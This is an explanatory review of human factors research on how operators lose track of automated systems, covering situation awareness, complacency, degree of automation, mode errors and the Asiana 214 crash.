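# How people lose track of fast automated systems when feedback is late or contradictory

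## What a supervisor of automation needs to know

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for a machine, monitors it and occasionally intervenes, while the machine does the continuous control. Airline pilots work this way for most of a flight. So do power grid controllers, engineers who keep cloud computing services running, safety drivers in self-driving test cars and, increasingly, people who hand tasks to AI agents. Here, "operator" means the person supervising the machine, whatever their job title.

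Operators rarely have direct contact with the process they are responsible for, and they know it mostly through the machine's reports. When those reports arrive late or contradict each other, an operator can lose track of the system while it keeps running at its own speed. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, have studied this problem since at least the 1960s.

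### The supervisory loop

Suppose an automatic controller keeps the water in a factory's supply tank at three metres by opening and closing an inlet valve. One operator watches the tank, along with dozens of other things. Information travels round a loop, and at each step it can arrive late, go missing or conflict with other information.

1. The process: water flows in and out. A change may take a while to show, since a big tank with a small leak looks like a sound tank for some time.
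2. The sensors: a float measures the level. Floats stick, readings arrive late and two gauges can disagree. Some parts of the process may have no sensor at all.
3. The automatic controller: it compares the reading with three metres and moves the valve. It does this whether the reading is right or wrong, and a successful correction keeps the level steady, which removes the most obvious sign of trouble.
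4. The display: software turns the data into numbers, colours and alarms. Designers decide what to leave out. A screen that refreshes once a minute can be a minute out of date, and it may show the position the computer ordered for the valve while the valve itself has jammed.
5. The operator: he or she reads the display, interprets it and decides whether to act. People who have been monitoring detect trouble and take over more slowly than people who have been controlling by hand, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.
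6. The intervention: the operator changes the target, works the valve by hand or switches the controller to another mode, a state in which it responds differently to the same input. The effect then has to come back through the first four steps. Until this feedback delay has passed, an operator who sees no change cannot tell a failed command from a slow one.

The standard description of supervisory control comes from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, compares the operator to a manager who gives general directions to human staff. The staff work out the detailed actions and then summarize the results for the manager. In the strict sense of supervisory control, the computer senses the result of its action and makes corrections itself. In a looser sense, it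 only translates a command into detailed actions, with no immediate feedback. The operator sees both through the same screen and may not know which is happening.

Sheridan divided the operator's work into five steps: plan what the automation should do, instruct the computer, monitor the execution, intervene when necessary, and learn from the result to improve the next plan. Feedback during monitoring is almost immediate. Turning an intervention into a new instruction takes longer, and turning a lesson into a new plan takes longest. An operator can therefore know what is happening now and still be following a plan that earlier results have already shown to be wrong.

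Designers partly determine how much the operator hears about. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) reproduces a ten-level scale of automation from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000). At level 5 the computer acts only with the operator's approval, and at level 6 the operator has a limited time to veto. From level 7 upward the computer acts first. It informs the operator as necessary at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only at the computer's own discretion at level 9, where even a fully attentive operator may never learn of an action.

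Sheridan and Hennessy started from the premise that a supervisor cannot be aware of every event at once, and might be unable to digest all the relevant facts even with access to them. They wanted displays to give the information needed for a particular decision "but no more". Such displays are hard to design because the facts that matter change when something breaks. Layers of automation that spare the operator detail during normal operation also make it very difficult to work out the state of the system in abnormal conditions.

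### Three levels of situation awareness

The operator needs what is usually called situation awareness. Fighter pilots coined the term to describe the mental demands of air combat, as John Flach recounts in Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*, the proceedings of a 1995 conference. The most influential definition, by the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future.

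At the water tank, perception means noticing that the level reads 3.0 metres and that the inlet valve is 80% open, up from 40% an hour ago.

Comprehension means understanding what the two readings mean together. If the level is steady while the valve keeps opening, more water is leaving the tank than before and the controller is making up the difference. The factory may be using more water, or a pipe may be leaking, so the supervisor can no longer take the normal level as a sign that all is well.

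Projection, the third level, means working out what comes next. The valve has opened by 40 percentage points in an hour and has 20 left. If the trend holds, it will be fully open in half an hour. After that the controller can't increase the flow any further, and the water level will start to fall. An operator who projects this has thirty minutes' notice of a problem that a low-level alarm would signal only after the water had begun to drop.

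Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, named attention and working memory as the main limits on situation awareness. Operators work around these limits by using mental models, their internal pictures of how the system works, to decide where to look and what a pattern of readings usually means. Charles Billings, a specialist in aviation automation, pointed out in Garland and Endsley's volume that operators can build a mental model only if the system is predictable, but that the model's expectations can lead them to attribute new symptoms to a familiar cause. If the factory always draws more water on Monday mornings, operators can mistake a leak that starts then for the usual rise in demand.

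Good awareness does not guarantee a good outcome. Endsley's chapter in the same proceedings cites a study of human error in aircraft accidents, 26.6% of which involved a poor decision by a crew that seemed to understand the situation well enough. Poor awareness can also do no harm, depending on the circumstances. For example, a disoriented pilot is much safer at high altitude than near the ground.

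The psychologist Richard Pew, writing in Garland and Endsley, distinguished ideal awareness (everything experts would want known, judged at leisure or even afterwards), achievable awareness (what a person could in practice have learned from well-designed equipment), and the awareness the operator actually had. If the tank has no meter on its outlet pipe, the true outflow is part of ideal awareness only, and it would be unfair to blame the operator for not knowing it.

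### How researchers measure it

One common method of measuring situation awareness is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Experimenters freeze a simulation, blank the displays and have a computer ask the operator questions drawn at random from a prepared set. The questions might be how far open the valve is, whether more water is leaving than usual, and when the valve will reach its limit. The experimenters then compare the answers with the true state of the simulation.

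Freezing the task to ask questions may change how people do it. *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) reported two studies that found no such change, but Pew, who liked the technique, was only partly persuaded. In one experiment, the same people worked both with and without freezes and never knew which to expect, so they may have prepared for questions every time. A later experiment used separate groups and again found no difference, but both groups had practised answering questions beforehand. Pew thought any effect of freezing mattered little when comparing two displays, because the interruption affects both.

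Other gaps seem more serious. Questions asked at random times give a good average picture but can miss the one moment that mattered. Blanking the screens also tests memory, so an operator who never memorised the valve position because it was always on display scores badly. The method also requires freezing the system, which is impossible with a real power grid.

Researchers can question operators while they work, which suits slow tasks with idle stretches. If the displays stay on and the experimenter times the answers, operators get credit for knowing where to look. But a question about a valve prompts the operator to check it, and Endsley warned against techniques that redirect attention because they may alter what they measure. A slow answer may also mean only that the operator was busy.

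Self-ratings are easy to collect, but people cannot lower their rating for information they don't know they are missing. The tank operator who watches only the level would report excellent awareness. Pew thought such ratings usually reflect little more than confidence. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, a well-known scale, also counts the demand on the operator's attention, so its score mixes awareness with workload.

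Colleagues' ratings of a person's awareness can agree closely and still measure something broader. In a US Air Force study of 200 F-15 pilots that Pew describes, peers and squadron commanders agreed closely about who had good awareness, with a correlation of 0.80. But when 40 of the pilots flew a demanding simulation, the combined ratings accounted for only 31% of the variance in independent instructors' scores. Pew thought the scale was so broad that it was closer to a rating of combat skill.

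Eye tracking records where the operator looked and when, without asking the operator any questions. A person can look at a reading without taking it in, though Pew expected that people would usually take in what they looked at. Even so, eye tracking reveals little beyond what the operator perceived. It can show that the operator's eyes rested on "80%", but not whether the operator drew any conclusion from it.

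Staging an event and timing the response comes closer to testing what matters in practice. In an experiment that Pew describes, Busquets and colleagues had pilots fly simulated approaches to an airport with two runways. A second aircraft seemed to be heading for the other runway, then turned toward the pilot's own, and the experimenters timed how quickly the pilot took evasive action. This tests one piece of knowledge at one moment, and a slow reaction might still come from a slow decision. Pew also suggested showing operators a set of instrument readings that no real condition could produce and timing how long they took to notice, but in 1995 he had no example of anyone trying it.

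### The dispute over "loss of situation awareness"

Accident investigators also adopted the term "situation awareness", and critics objected to how they used it. Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, accepted the concept as a description but not as a cause. The reasoning is circular when investigators infer from a pilot's wrong response that the pilot had lost awareness, and then explain the wrong response by that loss. At the 1995 conference, he compared this to explaining heat by caloric, a substance physicists once believed flowed from hot things to cold ones. The measurements of heat were sound and remain useful, although caloric explained nothing.

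Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, broadened the criticism, using complacency (checking automation less often than its real chance of failure warrants) as their main example. They argued that concepts like complacency replace one label with another instead of breaking a large concept into measurable parts. They also argued that no evidence can count against these concepts, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for. They wanted the field to study what operators do and spend less effort on inferred states of mind.

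By 2015, Dekker's objection to the phrase "loss of situation awareness" had become a moral one. In *The danger of losing situation awareness*, Dekker (2015) wrote that 85% of the 1996 reports by Australia's transport safety investigators referred to such a loss. He also described a prosecutor who argued that an operator had lost situation awareness and was therefore criminally negligent in an accident that killed two people. Anyone can show afterwards that an operator was unaware of something. Dekker argued that the "loss" is just the difference between what the operator knew then and what the investigator knows now.

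Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens answered the 2004 criticism of situation awareness in 2008. They argued that researchers can measure it through behaviour, physiology and ratings, that it differs from performance, and that claims about it can be proved false. Endsley replied to Dekker in 2015. She argued, according to Carsten and Vanderhaegen's summary in *Situation awareness* (2015), that the concept helps to diagnose how to improve a design and does not imply blaming the operator.

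The defenders' main evidence is Endsley's meta-analysis of 243 studies, cited by Endsley and Sasangohar (2025) in *Human factors and ergonomics*. Among the studies that used objective measures, 89% found that awareness predicted performance. The average correlation was 0.46, which means awareness accounted for about a fifth of the variation in performance. Bakdash and colleagues, whose own meta-analysis found a weaker link, objected that Endsley had selected statistically significant results, which pushes the average up. Endsley and Sasangohar counter that the critics ignored which aspects of awareness should logically affect which aspects of performance. That is fair if the researcher picks the relevant pairs before seeing the results, but picking them afterwards is circular again, so 0.46 is probably too high.

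Even a lower figure would partly answer the critics. A freeze experiment records the operator's answers before anyone knows how the task will end, so it avoids the circular reasoning Flach described. An accident report is still circular if its only evidence of lost awareness is the accident. A correlation across hundreds of experiments can't fix that, because it doesn't show what a particular crew knew at the time.

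Salmon, Walker and Stanton (2015) argued in *Broken components versus broken systems* that systems, not people, lose situation awareness. This view can be useful even to someone who doubts that a control room is aware of anything, because it leads investigators to look for where a piece of information stopped. Billings had given similar advice in Garland and Endsley, writing that deficient awareness does not cause anything and that investigators should name the component that failed, such as diverted attention or too little time to get the data.

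The working rule is therefore to name what the operator did not know, and why. Suppose the tank runs dry. "The operator lost situation awareness" is true but doesn't explain what went wrong. "The operator did not know that the valve had been opening for an hour, because the overview screen showed only the level" makes two claims that someone can check against the logs and the screen design. The right fix also depends on the reason. If the valve position was missing from the screen, the designers should add it. If it was there but the operator was busy with another alarm, a new display may do little and the workload needs attention. If the operator saw the valve opening but thought it was because of Monday, the fix is better training or a meter on the outlet pipe.

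## Why people stop noticing when automation is reliable

When automation rarely fails, operators have little reason to watch it and few chances to practise running the process by hand. They may then take a long time to notice a failure, and longer still to work out how to respond. Researchers have described this pattern for more than forty years, but they still disagree about what causes it and whether it affects experienced professionals as much as it affects students in a laboratory.

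### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known statement of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She wrote mainly about process industries, where operators run a plant from a control room. She argued that designers who think people are unreliable automate everything they can, then leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator must also monitor the automation and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge thought automation made people worse at both.

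Taking over from automation requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and swings around the target. After a long spell of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Taking over also tends to require more skill than usual, because something has usually gone wrong with the plant.

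Operators also need to know how a plant behaves, which they learn by controlling it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this experience. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators need a feel for what the plant is doing at the moment as well, and manual operators sometimes came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get it. Someone who has only been monitoring and has to act at once must decide with very little information.

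Citing Norman Mackworth's vigilance studies of 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore monitor the source, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm breaks. To keep operators attentive, some managers made them write down readings at intervals, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

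Even an operator who never tired would have trouble checking the computer's decisions, because the computer may weigh more factors than a person can, and do it faster. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, the operator's judgement may not be good enough to check it either. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may need the largest investment in operator training.

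### From a rare failure to a slow takeover

Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument, and it treats several problems at once. It helps to follow a single failure from start to finish.

Take the factory tank again. Suppose its level controller jams about once every 100 hours, and the operator has other work to do. Each hour of undetected trouble costs as much as 800 checks. If the operator looks every T hours, a fault that begins at a random moment goes unseen for T/2 hours on average. The cost per hour, counted in checks, is then:

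1/T + (800 × T/2) / 100

The first term is the cost of looking and the second is the cost of finding faults late. Their sum is smallest when T is half an hour. If the factory buys a better controller, which jams once every 10,000 hours, the second term shrinks a hundredfold at any given T, and the best interval grows to five hours. The total cost falls by nine tenths, but the average fault now goes unnoticed for two and a half hours instead of fifteen minutes.

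How often operators should check depends on the real chance of failure, so checking less often is not always complacent. Checking the new controller every five hours would be right, but checking it once a week would be complacent. Real operators don't know the failure rate, and they have little basis for estimating it if they have never seen the machine fail. They can also check too much. Bainbridge describes an experiment by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

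Between checks, the operator relies on a remembered picture of the system, which goes out of date. *Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) describes experiments in which people watched a map of aircraft for significant changes, such as a plane turning inbound or leaving its air lane. After interruptions of 30 or 120 seconds, they missed as many as 48% of the changes that happened meanwhile. They missed 30% even when they watched without a break, so the interruptions account for only part of the problem. To find a change without help, a person has to compare the screen with a memory of how it looked, and people remember few details. Participants also overestimated how good they were at finding changes.

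Automation can also make the failure itself hard to see, as the tank's controller did with the leak. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously rather than get worse gradually, as human performance tends to.

In experiments, people often miss an automated system's first failure and do better on later ones. Most experimenters stage several failures in one session, because a single failure per person yields little data. These experimenters may therefore underestimate how badly people do when a machine fails for the first time in years.

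To take over after noticing the failure, the operator still has to find out what state the process is in, diagnose the fault and regain control. In a car, there may be only a few seconds to do all of this. Bainbridge pointed out that when a plant responds oddly, an operator with rusty skills can't easily tell whether the plant is still faulty or the last correction was clumsy.

### Limited vigilance, other work or lost understanding

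An operator might miss a failure because nobody can stay attentive to a quiet screen for hours. The operator might also have been able to watch the screen but reasonably spent the time on other work. Or the operator might be looking straight at the screen but no longer understand the process well enough to see that something is wrong. These problems need different remedies. Taking away the other work should help in the second case but do little in the third.

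If limited vigilance fully explained why people stop noticing, their performance should decline over time even when they have no other tasks. Researchers have found such declines in several tasks that involve automation, including monitoring computer networks for intrusions, running semi-automated trains and controlling industrial processes.

The best-known experiment on complacency suggests that people miss automation failures because they are busy with other tasks. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simple simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions and missed some of them. The routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, for some participants and alternated between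 the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at catching the malfunctions the routine had missed.

The team then made monitoring the only task. People detected failures very efficiently, and whether reliability was constant or variable no longer mattered. The poor detection in the first experiment is therefore hard to blame on an inability to watch. People seem to have learned what to expect from the routine and focused on steering and fuel. When reliability kept changing, they may have kept checking because they never settled on an estimate of it.

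This does not refute Mackworth, because each session lasted half an hour, about as long as Bainbridge thought people could sustain attention, and the malfunctions came far more often than they would in a real cockpit. The sessions did not test how well people monitor during a night shift on which nothing happens. A low detection rate also does not prove complacency, because one would need to know how often the participants should have looked, given their other tasks. This gives some support to Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint that "complacency" is only a label.

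Endsley and Kiris (1995) provide evidence for the third explanation. They studied people doing a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice or makes decisions in a narrow field. When the program failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions. People who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that awareness most likely fell because people had shifted from actively working through the problem to passively receiving an answer.

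The participants had no second task, so divided attention can't explain the result. The experiment measured how quickly they made decisions after the failure, so it tested more than whether they were watching the screen. But it was too short to show the loss of skill over months or years that worried Bainbridge.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) describes a later experiment in which a computer found and identified a target, and either the pilot or the computer controlled the release of the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they kept the final decision. This result is harder to interpret than earlier ones because making the decision may have kept pilots mentally engaged or just given them a good reason to keep looking.

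The three explanations are compatible, and each best fits a different situation. Long, quiet watches strain vigilance. Operators with a lot of other work miss failures mainly because they are attending to that work. Lost understanding is clearest when people who had nothing else to do are slow to recover from a failure, though this explanation has less evidence behind it than the other two.

### What happens as the machine does more

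Endsley and Kiris's result suggests that an operator's ability to recover depends on how much of the job the machine has taken over, which researchers call the degree of automation. It increases when the machine acts with less human involvement or takes on later stages of the work. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the view that more automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens performance when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is a meta-analysis that Onnasch, Wickens and two others published in 2014, covering 18 experiments. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each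 experiment and calculated rank correlations. A correlation of +1 means the outcome rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means it fell with every step.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as operators rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
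| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in normal operation is the best supported of these results. Five of nine experiments pointed to worse recovery. With more automation, awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. The team also counted some operator errors, such as following wrong advice, as evidence of poor awareness, which is the circular reasoning Flach objected to.

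In six experiments, the machine went from only analysing information to also choosing the action, and this change had a correlation of −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. This suggests that people recover much better if they have been making the choices themselves, which fits the idea that active control maintains understanding. If so, a person who only approves an AI agent's proposed actions is at a disadvantage, because the agent has already chosen them. However, only two of the six experiments appear to have measured recovery, and both came from the same research group. A negative correlation is plausible, but this is too little evidence for a design rule.

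Endsley and Kiris had hoped that intermediate levels of automation would combine the benefits of manual control and full automation. The 2014 team found no level that did, since each increase in automation seemed to add some risk. They advised keeping operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions where recovery from failure is a serious concern.

### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

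The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubted that the results applied to professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they asked why the field's design advice still relied on a model that might predict so little about complex work.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, studied licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant. A computerized procedure system helped the crews test the plant's pressure relief valves. Eight crews each worked with a manual version and three increasingly automated ones, and in every scenario a valve failed to close. More automation did not significantly change the crews' workload or how well they handled the fault, but their measured situation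 awareness increased.

In their reply, Wickens and colleagues said this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect. The valve had failed, but the procedure system that was supposed to make the crews dependent had kept working, and a working aid should help people deal with a broken valve. The experiment also had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between normal operation and failure. They thought eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference. The operators had also reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased, which Jamieson and Skraaning had played down.

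Jamieson and Skraaning answered some of these objections well. The stuck valve had prevented the automated procedure from continuing, so for the crew, the automation had stopped doing its job. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they used three aviation incidents to argue that researchers define failure too narrowly. Even Endsley, who defends the lumberjack effect, agreed that the stuck valve resembled many real automation failures. To address the objection about sample size, Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios, which by their calculation raised the statistical power to 94%. They again found no significant effect on response time or performance.

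Their awareness result is less convincing. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various readings had been, and the experimenters compared these ratings with those of experts. As Wickens and colleagues point out, an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the 2014 meta-analysis used an equally loose definition of awareness. That is a fair criticism of the meta-analysis, but it does not show that the nuclear crews knew more about the state of the plant.

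The experiment is still good evidence that the trade-off isn't universal, because trained crews with a procedure aid handled a fault about as well with more automation as with less. But it can't show what the same crews would do after months without a fault, since every scenario contained one and people expect trouble in a simulator. The experiment therefore hardly tested the first steps toward a missed failure, in which a long run of success leads people to check less.

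Other experiments with professionals are inconclusive. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave 20 air traffic controllers an aid that warned of aircraft on conflicting paths. When the aid worked, the controllers did better with it than without it. When it was unreliable, they tended to do worse than without it, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

### Evidence from accidents and recent field reports

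Defenders of the lumberjack effect also point to accidents, which involve experienced people and real consequences. Endsley reviewed a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents related to automation, and judged that 58% involved crews who were out of the loop or had poor situation awareness. This shows that professionals can lose track of automated systems too, but we can't use the list to measure how much automation raises the risk, because it leaves out flights on which crews noticed a problem and dealt with it, as well as accidents that automation prevented.

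Millions of people use cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that earlier research on these cars gave mixed results. In some studies, drivers looked away from the road much more when the system was on. Some researchers found a harmful change in workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

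On August 10, 2024, a small uncrewed research vessel belonging to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) collided with a 45-foot pleasure boat on Lake Erie, off Monroe, Michigan. One person had a minor injury, and the research vessel, worth about $186,000, was a total loss. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in October 2026 (Schuler, 2026, *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*).

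The vessel was holding its position automatically, returning to preset points whenever it drifted more than 150 feet away. A remote pilot monitored it from shore, but the investigators called this passive and insufficient for the conditions. The pleasure boat's crew had little chance of noticing the vessel because only about a foot of its hull showed above the water, it was unlikely to appear on the radar of the boats in the area, and it had no horn.

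The case partly fits the general pattern, because holding position is dull to watch and the pilot had nothing to do as long as it went well. But the automation never failed. Its designers had not built it to look out for other boats. NOAA (2024), in its first notice of the accident, called the craft an "autonomous vessel", but the investigators found that it could not assess traffic or decide to avoid a collision, which left both to the pilot. Nothing in Schuler's account shows that months of trouble-free operation had made the pilot careless, and monitoring that was inadequate from the first day would explain the accident equally well.

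The safety board's advice to NOAA works for either explanation. The board asked the agency to match its remote monitoring to what each vessel can do by itself, the waters it operates in and the mode it is using.

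## How automation surprises its operators

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. It can happen to operators who are alert and looking at the right screen, even when no part of the system has failed. Most research on the subject is about airliners, where pilots supervise an autopilot and several connected systems, each with its own modes.

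Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University did much of the early work. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), they identified mode awareness as a challenge for designers and trainers in aviation and other fields. Mode awareness means knowing what the automation is doing and what it will do next.

### How a working system surprises someone

Suppose the controller of the factory tank has two modes. In level mode, the operator types a target depth and the controller moves the inlet valve to maintain it. In flow mode, the operator types a flow rate and the controller delivers it, however deep the water gets. An operator who wants three metres of water but types "3" in flow mode will get three litres a second, and the tank may overflow.

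A mode error is an action that would have been right in a different mode, such as typing a depth while the controller is in flow mode. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, treats this as a breakdown of person and machine together. The error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds to the same input differently depending on its mode.

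Operators lose track more easily when the machine changes mode by itself. Suppose the designers make the controller switch to flow mode whenever someone moves the valve by hand, so that it doesn't work against them. An operator nearly closes the valve for a moment, then lets go, expecting the controller to go back to maintaining three metres. Instead, it keeps the inflow at the trickle the operator left, and the tank slowly drains. A small label on the screen has changed from LEVEL to FLOW, but the depth still reads 3.0 metres and will for a while.

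The operator might not know which mode the controller is in, or might not know what the controller does in that mode. A brighter label might help an operator who missed the mode label. It would not correct the mental model of an operator who reads FLOW and wrongly believes that the controller still protects the level in that mode. To tell these cases apart, one can ask the operator which mode the controller is in, and then what it will do in that mode if the level falls.

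Mumaw, a human factors specialist at Boeing, pointed out in the presentation *What's it doing now?* (2000) that airline pilots select modes on one panel while the confirmation appears on another display, and that some modes change without any input from the pilots. Mumaw also thought that pilots learned a limited set of procedures without a framework for reasoning about what the system would do. Training covered the basics and left the rest to experience, but the cockpit gave too little feedback for pilots to work out the system's logic.

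Pilots seem to learn much about cockpit automation while carrying passengers. The magazine AeroSafety World quotes the accident investigator William Bramble on a 2012 study in which 60% of pilots did not feel comfortable with their understanding of the automation until they had flown with it for about three months. The pilots estimated that 42% of what they knew about it came from experience in service. A pilot who learns this way may not see a rare mode change until it matters.

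### What pilots look at and what they miss

Sarter and Woods began by collecting pilots' accounts of surprises with the flight management system, the computer that guides an airliner along its programmed route. They then had 20 airline pilots fly a scenario in a Boeing 737 training simulator, with events chosen to test what the pilots understood and whether they could keep track of the system's modes. The pilots could operate the system in standard situations, but gaps in their knowledge appeared when the situation was abnormal and time was short. This fits aviation researcher Earl Wiener's complaint, which Sarter and Woods took up, that automation is "clumsy" if it creates new work when pilots are already busiest.

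Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, tested pilots in a full simulator of the Airbus A320, whose automation was more capable and did more on its own. The pilots still made mode errors and were surprised by it, and they had more opportunities to intervene too late or not at all. Sarter and Woods argued that poor mode awareness was not simply a pilot problem.

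These studies showed that pilots lost track of modes, but not where they had been looking. In a 2007 experiment, Sarter, Mumaw and Christopher Wickens recorded the eye movements of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots on a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), summarizes the results. The pilots spent 31% of their time looking at the primary flight display, which shows speed, altitude and attitude, 25% at the navigation display, and only 2.5% at the mode labels at the top of the primary display. A glance at the labels lasted 0.40 seconds on average, compared with 0.60 seconds for the other instruments on that display.

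Three times during the flight, the experimenters made the display show a mode that was wrong for that phase. Each time, 10 to 12 of the 20 pilots looked at the false label. Only one of them noticed an error, on one occasion early in the descent. Since about half the pilots looked and still missed the error, moving or enlarging the labels would probably have solved only part of the problem.

However, the false labels did not change how the aircraft flew. A pilot who compared the label with the speed and altitude would have found the aircraft doing what it should, and might reasonably have ignored the label. In a real surprise, the aircraft eventually does something wrong, so the experiment provides little evidence about how long a real surprise would go unnoticed. It does show that the labels alone gave these pilots almost no warning.

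Another event in the experiment was closer to a real surprise. The experimenters had air traffic control change the aircraft's cruising altitude. When the pilot entered the new altitude, the automation switched to a mode in which the aircraft would not begin its descent automatically at the planned point unless the pilot took an extra step. Before that point, level flight looked the same in either mode, so a pilot watching only altitude and speed could not see the problem coming.

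In a 2006 study by Björklund and colleagues, 12 professional pilots flew simulated flights from Amsterdam to London. The automation changed mode 418 times, either on a pilot's command or by itself. The pilots looked at the mode labels within 10 seconds of 47% of the changes and between 10 and 20 seconds after another 13%. They never checked the remaining 40%. They checked the changes they had commanded about as often as the automatic ones, so they may have assumed that pressing a button had produced the mode they wanted.

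Pilots also remember modes poorly. In a small experiment by Diez and colleagues, five Boeing 777 pilots stopped during simulated flights to answer questions about what the instruments had shown. They recalled altitude, speed and position well. They could report that some mode was active but often could not name it.

Dill and Young found more attention to the labels when they recorded 10 airline crews flying approaches in a NASA simulator. At least one of the two pilots was looking at the labels about 12% of the time, and the monitoring pilot looked at them every 4.1 seconds on average. The 12% figure combines both pilots and covers only approaches, when modes matter a lot, so it does not contradict the 2.5% for single pilots over a whole flight. The comparison suggests that average viewing time is a poor measure of danger, because a pilot can read a label of a few letters very quickly.

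Eye tracking can also understate what pilots know, because people can be aware of information they have not looked at directly (Mumaw and Billman, *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*).

Pilots in these studies mostly judged the automation by what the aircraft was doing. This usually works, and it also catches problems that no mode label would reveal. But the current speed and altitude don't show what the automation will do when they change, because that depends on the mode.

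### Asiana flight 214

On July 6, 2013, a Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The captain flying was experienced but still training on the 777. An instructor monitored from the other seat, and a first officer observed from behind them.

The weather was clear, but the radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service. Air traffic control told the crew to hold 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway. The crew let the aircraft get about 400 feet above the normal path by that point, and then had to lose both height and speed.

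The autothrottle, which moves the engines' thrust levers, had three modes that matter here:

- In SPD, it adjusts thrust to keep the speed the pilots have selected.
- In THR, it sets the thrust for a climb or descent. The autopilot keeps the selected speed by raising or lowering the nose.
- In HOLD, its motors have no power and the levers stay where they are.

The autothrottle was in speed (SPD) mode when the captain looked for a way to descend faster. The table is based on the captain's statements to investigators and the US National Transportation Safety Board's timeline, which the pilot James Albright reproduces in a case study.

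| Seconds before impact | What happened | Autothrottle mode on display | What the captain believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | The captain selected "flight level change". The automation began a climb, because the selected altitude was 3,000 feet | THR | Thrust would drop and the aircraft would descend faster |
| 81 to 77 | The captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle | HOLD, in a green box for 10 seconds | The autothrottle would control the speed again when he released the levers |
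| 35 | At 500 feet, the speed fell to the selected 137 knots | HOLD | The autothrottle would add thrust to keep 137 knots |
| 19 | At 219 feet, the speed was 122 knots and falling | HOLD | The autothrottle would prevent a dangerously low speed |

The climb was the first surprise. Less than a minute earlier, the captain had set a target altitude of 3,000 feet in case the crew had to abandon the landing, and he had apparently forgotten it. He noticed the climb within three seconds because the aircraft should have been descending. His correction caused a second surprise, which took much longer to show. The speed was meant to fall from about 165 knots to 137, so for over 40 seconds a falling speed looked right. At 500 feet the speed was exactly on target, but the engines were idling and nothing would stop it from falling further.

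None of the three pilots noticed HOLD. The instructor was busy moving the flaps around the time the captain selected flight level change, and the captain did not call out the selection, though the airline required it. HOLD was also sometimes harmless. Earlier in the same approach, the autothrottle had been in HOLD while the autopilot kept the speed by adjusting the nose. Once the autopilot was off, HOLD meant that neither system was controlling the speed.

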